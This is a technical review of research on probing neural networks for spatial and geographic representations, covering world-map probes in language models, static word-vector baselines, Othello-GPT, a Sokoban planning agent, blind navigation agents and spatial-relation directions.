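Probes recover locations more accurately from larger models. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) repeated the world experiment on ten families of models, some of them tiny. Even the smallest models contained some geographic information, and scores rose consistently with size within each family. Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to use. To test whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This control is weak, because a copy gives the probe no new directions to use.

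Errors shrank on every continent as the Pythia models grew, but the relative differences between countries widened. Errors were larger for southern places and for places in countries that appeared less often in a sample of the training text. A place's population made no difference. This pattern would make sense if the accuracy of the coordinates depended on how much text about each country the model was trained on.

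### What word statistics already contain

Researchers had found geography in word statistics well before large language models. As Godey and colleagues recount, Louwerse and Benesh showed in 2012 that the places of Middle-earth can be located from word co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings* alone. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result such statistics can reproduce. He used static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, and did not run the place names through a network. The vector for "Caspian Sea" is the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "Sea", or the phrase's own vector if the vocabulary includes one.

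Barenholtz tested three sets of static word vectors on the same 39,585 places, with the same division into training and test data and the same kind of probe. He scored only the names that contained a word in the vocabulary, which were between 85% and 92% of the total. The R² scores were 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText. He also looked for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names in each part of the world. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to American universities such as Purdue. A probe can add up many weak cues like these, even though the words themselves give no coordinates.

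Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how position can enter word vectors. Suppose that the chance of two words appearing together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

Training the vectors amounts to finding the main patterns in the table of these co-occurrences. For evenly spaced items on a line, such as years, the patterns are waves. The slowest wave rises from one end of the line to the other, and each of the others oscillates faster than the one before. A linear probe can combine the waves to recover position, and each extra wave makes the estimate more precise. For items on a circle, such as months, the waves come in sine and cosine pairs, so the vectors form a loop. The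 loop remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing the names of two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season.

If this is right, word associations and maps are compatible explanations, because associations that weaken with distance can give vectors a geometry that mirrors the layout of places. Barenholtz's baseline therefore shows how much of the score requires no processing by a language model, which helps determine whether a probe exceeds its floor. It does not show that the shared information has a non-spatial format.

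Garg set an even simpler floor by predicting coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of every sequence of two to four characters in a name:

| Places | Spelling floor | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

The shares of possible improvement are based on a maximum score of 1. Spelling predicts the locations of world places as well as the best static word vectors do, though Garg also allowed nonlinear predictors and scored every name. Spelling may do well partly because about a quarter of the original world entries included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark kept this information but moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Even so, the Llama-2 probes achieve most of the possible improvement for the world and the United States.

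For New York, neither model scores above the 95% interval for Garg's floor, which runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The 70B model's score of 0.359 lies inside the interval, and the 7B model's score of 0.219 lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that big enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities, because the larger model scored better. However, the larger model may simply make better use of the borough names and numbers in the text.

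### Sorting places into countries

Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap, because they cannot tell which place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. This covered 89% of the places. He scored every method on the same 5,984 test places:

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
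|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Once someone has identified the place, a fixed article vector matches Pythia-2.8B on R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can offset many good predictions. Pythia may have made such errors by confusing places with similar names, which cannot happen with the article vectors.

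A high R² can also come from sorting places into the right countries without ordering them within each country. About 96% of the variance in latitude, and 97% in longitude, lies between countries. Barenholtz built a predictor that receives each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. It puts Sapporo and Nagasaki on the same spot, yet it scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 models. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which erased all order within countries. The R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

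A map with a typical error of 758 km would be too imprecise to order the towns of Belgium, so poor ordering within countries doesn't rule out a map. The activations also contain more local geography than the table suggests. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, a new probe's R² was 0.01 or less, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Presumably the original probe's weights mainly separated countries, where the largest errors are. Also removing what the activations shared with static word vectors lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. The probe used the same weights for every country, so these correlations are some evidence of a common north–south and east–west code. Features for states and provinces could also contribute to them, particularly in large countries.

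Barenholtz's most demanding test left a whole continent out of the training data, and every method failed. For latitude, Llama-2-7B's R² fell to −0.22, worse than guessing the average, and the prediction for a typical European place was 34 degrees off, even though the training data included Canada, which is at similar latitudes. Together with Gurnee and Tegmark's moderate success on missing countries, this suggests regional features that overlap between neighbours but do not form one global grid. A code whose directions change gradually from one continent to the next would also fit both results.

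Llama-2 still has a clear advantage. It must identify each place from its name, whereas the article vectors are already matched to the right place and come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. Reducing Llama-2's activations to 300 dimensions, to match the static vectors, lowered its R² by no more than 0.02. Averaging the model's input vectors over the whole name gave an R² of only 0.53 and 0.60, so most of its accuracy comes from later processing. Within continents, it orders places by latitude with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GloVe. Barenholtz did not test Llama-2-70B, which may do better.

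He also sets aside causal evidence, since static vectors offer no comparison for it. This excludes the neuron experiments and studies such as *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023), which located candidate spatial representations in two language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and altered them. The changes affected how well the models predicted the next word and performed a task that relies on geography. This supports the claim that the models use spatial information, but a change in performance is less specific evidence than an answer that moves from one city to another in a predicted direction.

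### Longitude as a loop

The longitude results for missing continents are harder to interpret because longitude wraps around. Places at 179° E and 179° W are two degrees apart on the globe but 358 degrees apart in the values a probe has to predict. Barenholtz's median error for Oceania with Pythia was 181 degrees. Two longitudes can be at most 180 degrees apart on the globe, so he calculated the errors without accounting for the wraparound.

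A network could instead store longitude λ as a loop, with cos λ along one direction of the activation and sin λ along another. If it did so perfectly, an ordinary linear probe for longitude, trained on places spread evenly from 20° W to 150° E, would put a place at 100° W near 47° E, an error of 147 degrees. Always guessing the average training longitude would give an error of 165 degrees. Llama-2-7B's median error for the held-out Americas was 152.5 degrees, so that result is consistent with either a perfect loop or almost no information about longitude. The failure on latitude, which doesn't wrap around, is better evidence against a global grid.

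The wrap-around of longitude can provide a better test of geometry than a linear fit, which can succeed on country labels alone. If the activations formed a loop, a probe trained to predict the cosine and sine of longitude (cos λ and sin λ) only on places from Europe to Japan could still locate the Americas correctly, because part of a circle determines the rest. The probe could not do this from labels for European and Asian countries alone.

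In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method than training a probe. They took a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector and chose a few places at opposite extremes. They subtracted one group's vectors from the other's to get an axis, then ranked places by their similarity to it. With so few examples, the method has little opportunity to memorise a map.

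Feuerstein and colleagues looked for a loop by dividing well-known populated places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data into three arcs and scoring each separately with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of places is in the right order and 0 if the order is random. The score was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.848 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The Pacific arc contains the jump from 180° E to 180° W, so they took its high score as a tentative sign that the model may represent longitude as a circle. They are still working on a circular projection.

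This is weak evidence for a loop, since three arcs can each be well ordered without joining into one. Many of the well-known places on the Pacific arc are probably in North America, and ranking those from west to east doesn't involve the date line. The texts also included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", which makes it easy to sort places by country. Even a clear loop wouldn't prove that a model had learned more than word associations, since months form a loop in static word vectors.

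### Stored geography and new layouts

Language models store a good deal of geographic information that is easy to read out. At the scale of the world and the United States, they hold more of it than spelling and averaged word vectors provide, and the interventions suggest that models use at least some of it. It is still unclear whether they store it as shared coordinates or as many overlapping regional features. The ordering of places within countries is evidence for coordinates, at least locally, but the probes' failure on continents left out of their training data is evidence against a single global set.

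The locations of real places are facts a model could learn in training. Budapest is in Hungary in every text that mentions it, so training can attach a location to the name, and a probe can later read that location without the model doing any spatial reasoning. The word "lamp" has no fixed location for training to attach. In newly described rooms, the lamp may be east of the desk in one description and west of it in the next, but its static word vector is the same in both. To represent where the lamp is, a model has to combine the relations stated in the text as it reads. A model might do this well even if it knows little geography, and finding a perfect world map in its weights would not show that it has this ability.

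## Maps decoded square by square in games and navigation

Board games, like newly described rooms, give a network a new arrangement every time. Because boards are divided into squares, a researcher can decode what is on each square from the network's activations and assemble the results into a picture of the board.

There are several ways to produce such a picture:

- *One classifier per square.* For a board of 64 squares, the researcher trains 64 probes on the same activation, and each reports the contents of its own square.
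- *One small classifier for every square.* Some networks have a memory divided into squares like the board. The researcher applies the same weights to each part of that memory in turn.
- *A classifier that takes coordinates.* Its input is an activation together with a cell's row and column, and its output is what that cell contains.
- *A decoder that draws the whole map.* A separate network turns one activation into a complete floor plan.

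Decoding a board square by square produces a grid however the network's activations are organized, so a clear picture doesn't show that the network stores the board as a map.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game.

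In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The network has eight layers and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stands for the square where a player put a disc. The input doesn't include the discs' colours, which discs are flipped, or which squares are next to each other.

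Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Garg recounts that nonlinear probes reached accuracies between 0.88 and 0.98, while linear probes reached only 0.76 to 0.79. This gap suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Changing the activations so that they encoded a different board also changed the moves the network predicted.

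In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler explanation. Linear probes worked very well when trained to distinguish discs belonging to the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("theirs"), instead of black from white. One likely reason the network stores discs this way is that the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players, so the network can use the same weights on every turn.

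A linear probe cannot easily recover disc colours from this code. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "theirs" when white is. Write m = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and p = 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc's colour is then the product p × m, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of p and m. The two combinations that mean "black", (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the two that mean "white". A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so some of its success in 2022 came from the probe calculating the colours itself.

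Garg measured how much of the board is predictable without working out any flips. He ran the released network on 1,000 random games, in which its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions, and trained new probes. He compared them with three floors based on increasingly informative summaries of the moves:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy for black, white or empty | Accuracy for mine, theirs or empty |
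|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Floor: move number and the square's position | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor: also which recent moves were on or near the square | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor: also who played on the square, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.985 |

The strictest floor is the score from predicting the board as if no disc had ever changed colour. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board, and the gap between the two comes entirely from flips. The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, so knowing where each player put discs is enough to explain its accuracy. The nonlinear probe for black and white recovers 45% of the gap, and the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92%. As Garg acknowledges, a summary that included guesses about flips would raise the floor. But placement alone gives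 the right answer for only 65% of occupied squares, so a probe that is right 98.6% of the time must be using information that depends on flips.

### Editing one square

The linear code also makes the board easy to edit. In Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, the edit is

h → h + γw

where h is the activation at one layer, w is the probe's direction for one square in one state, such as "C3 is theirs", and γ sets the size of the change. They used γ = 5 and made the edit at all eight layers, each with its own w.

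If the first of three squares in a row is empty, the second holds an opponent's disc and the third holds one of the player's own, the player can legally move on the first square because this traps the disc on the second. If an edit changes the third square to "theirs" and the squares beyond it are empty, that move is no longer legal, unless it traps discs in another direction. The network should then stop predicting the move, which is two squares away from the edit. To score their edits, Chawla and colleagues compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The edits moved the predictions towards the legal moves on the altered board, which is good evidence that the network uses its information about the board.

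They also tested whether the same directions work under different rules. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any of their own discs.
- In Iago, the rules are those of Othello, but a random rearrangement decides which token stands for which square.

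For NoMidFlip, the probe directions were almost the same as for ordinary Othello, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. Even so, directions learned from one game worked nearly as well for editing the other game's board as directions learned from that other game.

Iago is the most revealing variant for the question of format. Its directions were unrelated to those of ordinary Othello (0.03) until Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other, which raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. They then found a single rotation for the network's activations. When they gave the network ordinary Othello moves and applied this rotation at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

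They conclude that the network learned an abstract structure that does not depend on the tokens. This seems right, but the structure need not be a map. Suppose the network represented each of the 64 squares with its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, as in a one-hot code. Two such sets of directions would also match perfectly after a rotation, because they have the same shape, but neither would show which squares are neighbours.

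### Rules and neighbouring squares

Othello-GPT must have some information about neighbouring squares, since it predicts moves that trap lines of discs. This information could be in the weights that read the board instead of in the model's representation of the board. Studies of individual neurons give this idea some support. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues found that a neuron in an early layer responds to a move that traps discs and then changes the stored state of those discs, as recounted in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). Singh and colleagues found neurons that check for particular trapping patterns, mostly in layers 5 and 6.

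These neurons partly answer Guest and Martin's question about who reads the map, because they show how the input updates the board and which later operations use it. But if each neuron handles only its own few squares, the network may work more like a set of rules for specific squares than like a player looking along a line.

Cao and colleagues studied how the same network responds to illegal moves. A move can be illegal because it goes on an occupied square, traps nothing, or is legal only for the other player. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished the three kinds of violation. The total probability the network assigns to illegal moves stays low for most of the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

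They also looked for violations without training a probe, by measuring how far the activation travels between consecutive moves:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

Here zₜ is the activation after move t. They compared each distance with its usual value at that point in legal games, then compared the four steps starting at a move with the four before it. The steps tended to become shorter after an illegal move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this measure ranked the illegal move as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on moves that trap nothing (76%) than on moves to occupied squares (60%).

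Moves to occupied squares should be the easiest violations to spot, since every occupied square except the four central ones appears in the list of moves. Moves that trap no pieces can be recognised only from the current colours on the board, so the better result for these moves is consistent with the network tracking the board. However, the distributions for legal and illegal moves overlap a great deal, and Cao and colleagues leave for later work a test of whether changing the activations would cause violations.

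Training data also make a difference. Cao and colleagues describe Vafa and colleagues' tests of a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. Two sequences of moves can lead to the same board, but this version predicted a next move after one that it rejected after the other. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Championship games cover a much narrower range of positions, so remembering common sequences may be enough to predict them. Evidence that one version of Othello-GPT represents the board therefore does not show that every network trained on the game does.

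### Plans on a Sokoban board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban and has a memory already laid out like the game's board. In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 room with walls. The agent cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has an 8×8 memory with 32 numbers for every square. Its weights are convolutional, so the network updates each square from that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. It updates the memory three times before each action. The design does not require it to predict the effects of its actions.

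For each square, Bush and colleagues looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so neither is in the input.

A single small linear classifier handles all 64 squares. The 1×1 version takes the 32 numbers in the network's memory for one square and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers. The 3×3 version also takes the numbers for the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Both versions were far more accurate than classifiers of the same kind that were trained on the raw picture of the board, and the 3×3 version was hardly more accurate than the 1×1. The network therefore keeps the plan for each square mostly in that square's part of the memory.

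The raw picture is a weak baseline because a classifier given only one square, or nine, cannot tell where the nearest target is, while the network's memory can combine information from the whole board. Beating this baseline shows that the memory at each square includes information from distant squares, but a model given the whole board might also have predicted many of the agent's moves.

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, which usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In some puzzles the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 more memory updates, the decoded plans became more accurate.

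To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the classifier's direction for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares on the short route, and the direction for a suitable move at the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random directions of similar size.

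| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often on average, but their results varied widely between random sets. The edits with trained directions were much more consistent. They also affected squares that had not been edited. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, new arrows appeared along the rest of the long route.

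The evidence for a map-like format is stronger here than in Othello-GPT. The same vector represents "a box will leave this square to the right" everywhere on the board, and neighbouring squares occupy neighbouring places in memory, where the next update processes them together. But the designers built in this arrangement by choosing a convolutional memory. The network learned to store plans in it, with each part of a plan at the matching square. Bush and colleagues expected this alignment because of the network's architecture. They also report signs of planning in a ResNet, another kind of network that usually uses convolution.

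### Navigation without sight

A network whose memory has no grid avoids this difficulty. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn to reach a given point inside computer models of real houses. An agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It has no camera or wall sensor, so it can detect a wall only by trying to move and finding that its position has not changed as expected. Its recurrent memory, an LSTM, is a plain list of numbers.

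In houses that were not used in training, these agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Wijmans and colleagues also scored each route's efficiency, from zero for a failure to 100 for the shortest path, and the agents averaged 62.9. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46, even though it was told whether to turn left or right at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

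To find out what a blind agent's memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it, once the agent had reached its goal, into a second blind agent at the original starting point. They then trained the second agent to make the same journey. It scored 85.0 because it skipped many of the first agent's detours. It did equally well travelling from the goal back to the start, and it sometimes crossed areas that the first agent had not visited.

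The rise from 62.9 to 85.0 overstates how much the memory helped. In one control, the second agent started with an empty memory. In another, its memory came from an untrained network that Wijmans and colleagues had moved along the first agent's path. The trained memory beat both by 13 points, so the controls must have scored about 72, well above 62.9. The comparison with the untrained memory is more informative because both networks received the same path, so it shows that training changed what the memory kept.

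These results are consistent with a map, but a remembered route with its detours removed would also explain most of them. An agent that remembered only a few turning points could skip the detours and follow the points in reverse. Wijmans and colleagues found that the memory loses information about detours, and they accept that this partly explains the shortcuts. The crossings of unvisited areas are better evidence of a map. A stricter test would send the second agent to a new goal away from the original route, where a list of turning points would be much less useful.

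They also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final memory, showing where an agent could walk. The plan only had to cover places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and true walkable areas, as a share of the area covered by either, averaged 32.5% for the trained memory and 12.5% for the untrained one.

Some of the detail in these plans comes from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. When an agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as if the agent had been in a corridor. The agent might never have touched it, but the decoder was trained on many houses and could have learned that walls often come in pairs. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory alone is not enough to predict unvisited places. They also found no convincing evidence that a decoder could recover floor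 plans from agents with a depth camera, and suggest that those agents had easier ways to solve the task. An agent can therefore navigate successfully without a memory that a researcher can decode into a floor plan.

### Text grids in a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move an agent to a goal on square grids with 7 to 15 cells per side. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per cell. The model moved the agent one step at a time and wrote out some reasoning before each move.

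Arghal and colleagues trained probes to classify each grid cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding (which filled out the smaller grids). Each probe received the cell's coordinates and an activation from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. On 11×11 grids, an MLP classified about 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe about 39.1%. The researchers concluded that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

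That conclusion doesn't follow, because this linear probe could do badly even if the code were linear. Its score for "goal" at the cell (x, y) is

a·h + bx + cy + d

where h is the activation and a, b, c and d are learned weights. The activation adds the same amount to the score of every cell. If the score is higher in the east than in the west for one grid, it is higher by exactly the same amount for every other grid, wherever the goal is. To find the goal, a probe has to compare its coordinates with those of the cell, which an MLP can do and this linear probe cannot. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's coordinates directly from the activation, or use a separate probe for each cell, as in the Othello studies.

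The MLP probe labelled the true goal cell as "goal" between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on grid size, and the agent's cell as "agent" between 72% and 100% of the time. But it also gave these labels to many nearby cells, so most of the labels were wrong. When Arghal and colleagues took only the most likely cell for the goal and for the agent, that cell was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The probe was much worse at finding walls.

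The activation may hold only the approximate coordinates of the agent and the goal, not a picture of the whole grid. A rough row and column for each would be enough for the MLP probe to mark a patch of cells around it. The missing walls make this explanation more plausible, because a picture of the maze would include them.

After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy in decoding the layout fell from about 75% to 60%, while the best decoder's accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Perhaps the model no longer needs the layout at that point in the text once it has selected a move. It can also still attend to the grid in the prompt, so a lower score at one token does not mean the whole network has lost the information.

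To test whether the model acts on the decoded map, Arghal and colleagues worked out which moves would be best if that map were correct. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many mistakes come from an inaccurate representation of the grid. Some of this overlap could be chance, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid often lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would be correct on any inaccurate map. The true grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one, at about 87% on average, so the model must use details of the grid that the decoded map lacks.

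Patching mostly failed to change the model's moves. Copying activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different place changed them only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Patching all layers at the grid's tokens is almost the same as changing the prompt. Patching a single layer at the kind of token that the probes read had no effect. The layout can be partly decoded, but these experiments don't show that the model uses the decoded information.

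### Maps that models write on request

Researchers can also ask a language model to write down its map. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with models that explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects. At each step a model could turn, walk to an object or look around. It received either a short description, such as "front-left and near", or an image. The researchers repeatedly asked for a map in a fixed format that gave the coordinates and facing direction of every object the model had seen.

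Zhang and colleagues call this probing, but it uses the model's output rather than its activations. The two best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 80.0% and 81.4% for their final maps when they explored through text, and 32.2% and 52.1% when they explored through images. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 72.4% for placing objects when it first saw them, but its final map scored only 42.0% for position. Zhang and colleagues found that models often replaced correct positions with wrong ones. If someone moved an object after the first exploration, models tended to keep its old position even after seeing the new one, particularly with images.

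A map that the model writes out can be read without a trained probe, but asking for a map imposes a format. A model that had stored only relations such as "the lamp is east of the desk" could work out coordinates when asked, and these models could write long chains of reasoning first. The coordinates might therefore not exist anywhere in the network until the model calculated them.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct map before asking questions about the rooms, and both models scored about 95%. This shows that such a map contains the necessary information and that the models can use a map they are given, but not that they consult a map of their own when they aren't asked for one. Comparing the maps a model writes with the maps a probe decodes for the same rooms would help test this. If both maps put the lamp in the same wrong place, and the model's later moves fit that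 mistake, it would be hard to attribute the mistake to the request for a map or to the probe.

### Where the grid comes from

We can see how much of a decoded map comes from the method by imagining its squares shuffled. If a researcher trained 64 separate probes on Othello-GPT but assigned them to random places on the picture, every probe would be exactly as accurate as before, because none of them uses the position of its square. The picture would look scrambled only because the researcher had arranged it differently. The accuracy of separate probes is evidence that the network tracks 64 things, but not of how the network arranges them.

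The Sokoban classifier applies the same 160 weights at every square, reading the part of the network's memory that matches the square's place on the board. Scrambling the match between memory and board would make it output the plan for the wrong square, so its success is evidence that the memory is arranged spatially. But a convolutional network has much of this arrangement before training, since information about a square enters the memory at the matching place and spreads only through neighbours. The result shows that this network works with a map-like memory, though it is poor evidence that networks develop such memories on their own.

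Probes that take coordinates as input, and decoders that draw whole floor plans, can add the most information that the network itself does not encode. They can produce a filled grid when the network encodes only two positions, or a corridor when it encodes only one wall. An untrained network is a useful control for decoders, as in the study of blind agents, because the decoder can learn the same facts about houses from either network. This control cannot show whether the information gained through training was a floor plan or something simpler, such as the turning points of a route.

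The arrangement of squares in Othello-GPT could be tested more directly. A researcher could take the probe directions for 60 of the 64 squares and fit a rule that predicts each direction from the square's row and column. If the network represents the squares in shared coordinates, the rule should also give working directions for the other four, and adding those directions to an activation should change the predicted moves. The rule would fail on all four if the directions for the 64 squares were unrelated. Similar directions for neighbouring squares would be weaker evidence of shared coordinates, because neighbouring squares also tend to fill up at similar times and change colour together.

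## Object positions in described and pictured scenes

A sentence such as "The lamp is to the left of the desk" locates the lamp relative to the desk but doesn't give its exact position. Researchers usually study how a model represents such a scene by looking for directions in activation space, such as possible directions for "left" and "above". Such a direction could be a coordinate axis along which every object in the scene has a position, or a category label that marks an object as "left" without specifying exactly where it is.

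### Directions from one-sentence scenes

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, sentences built from 61 everyday objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). They recorded the activation at the last word of each sentence and trained a linear probe to name the relation. The probe was 100% accurate at all three layers they report. However, every sentence states its relation, so a search for words such as "above" or "left" would also be 100% accurate.

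The probe's weights are more interesting than its score. It has one weight vector for each relation, and Tehenan and colleagues reduced the six vectors to three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then measured how far each pair of opposites was from pointing in exactly opposite directions. In this table, 0° means exact opposites and 90° means unrelated directions:

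| Pair of relations (layer 24) | Full activation space | After PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

After PCA, the six relations look like three opposing pairs, arranged like the axes of a room. In the full space, only left and right are close to opposite. PCA can exaggerate opposition because it captures the differences among vectors and removes what they have in common. It always turns two vectors of equal length into exact opposites, though the effect is weaker with six.

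Tehenan and colleagues also compared sentences that used a compound relation, such as "diagonally above and to the right", with the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". In the plane they found with PCA, the two differed by 6° on average. With all three dimensions the difference ranged from 4° to 34°, and in the full space it was about 67°.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they asked it where the object was and steered it by adding one of the directions at the last token, just before it answered. The model named the intended direction in 446 of 600 trials (74.3%). Out of 100 trials per direction, it did so in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind".

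Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens. This doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst, or why "to the left of", a longer phrase, never failed. If the model had a front-back axis and used it to answer, pushing the activation one way should produce "in front" about as often as pushing it the other way produces "behind". The vectors for the two relations are almost exact opposites in the three-dimensional space, which would also lead us to expect this symmetry, but the model's answers don't show it. Either PCA discarded something the model needs to represent "behind", or the model has no single axis for depth. A general bias against answering "behind" could also contribute, and Tehenan and colleagues report no trials with random directions that would reveal it.

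The successful trials don't establish a map either, since a vector added at the last token may simply favour the word "above".

### Puzzles that take several steps

A map should be most useful when a model has to combine several statements. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested this with three kinds of puzzle:

- *Relations.* The prompt gives statements such as "D is behind C" and "B is left of A", then asks where E is relative to A.
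- *Headings.* It gives a starting direction and a series of turns, then asks which way "you" are facing.
- *Programs.* It gives a starting point, (0, 0, 0), and a series of moves, reflections and other operations, then asks for the final position.

The models had to choose one of four answers without writing out any reasoning. In English, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B got 49% of the relation puzzles, 28% of the heading puzzles and 62% of the programs right. Guessing would give 25%.

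Linear probes for the correct position reached a peak R² of 0.37 for relations (layer 19) and 0.40 for programs (layer 20). These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives about 0.25 for programs. For headings, R² was about zero at every layer.

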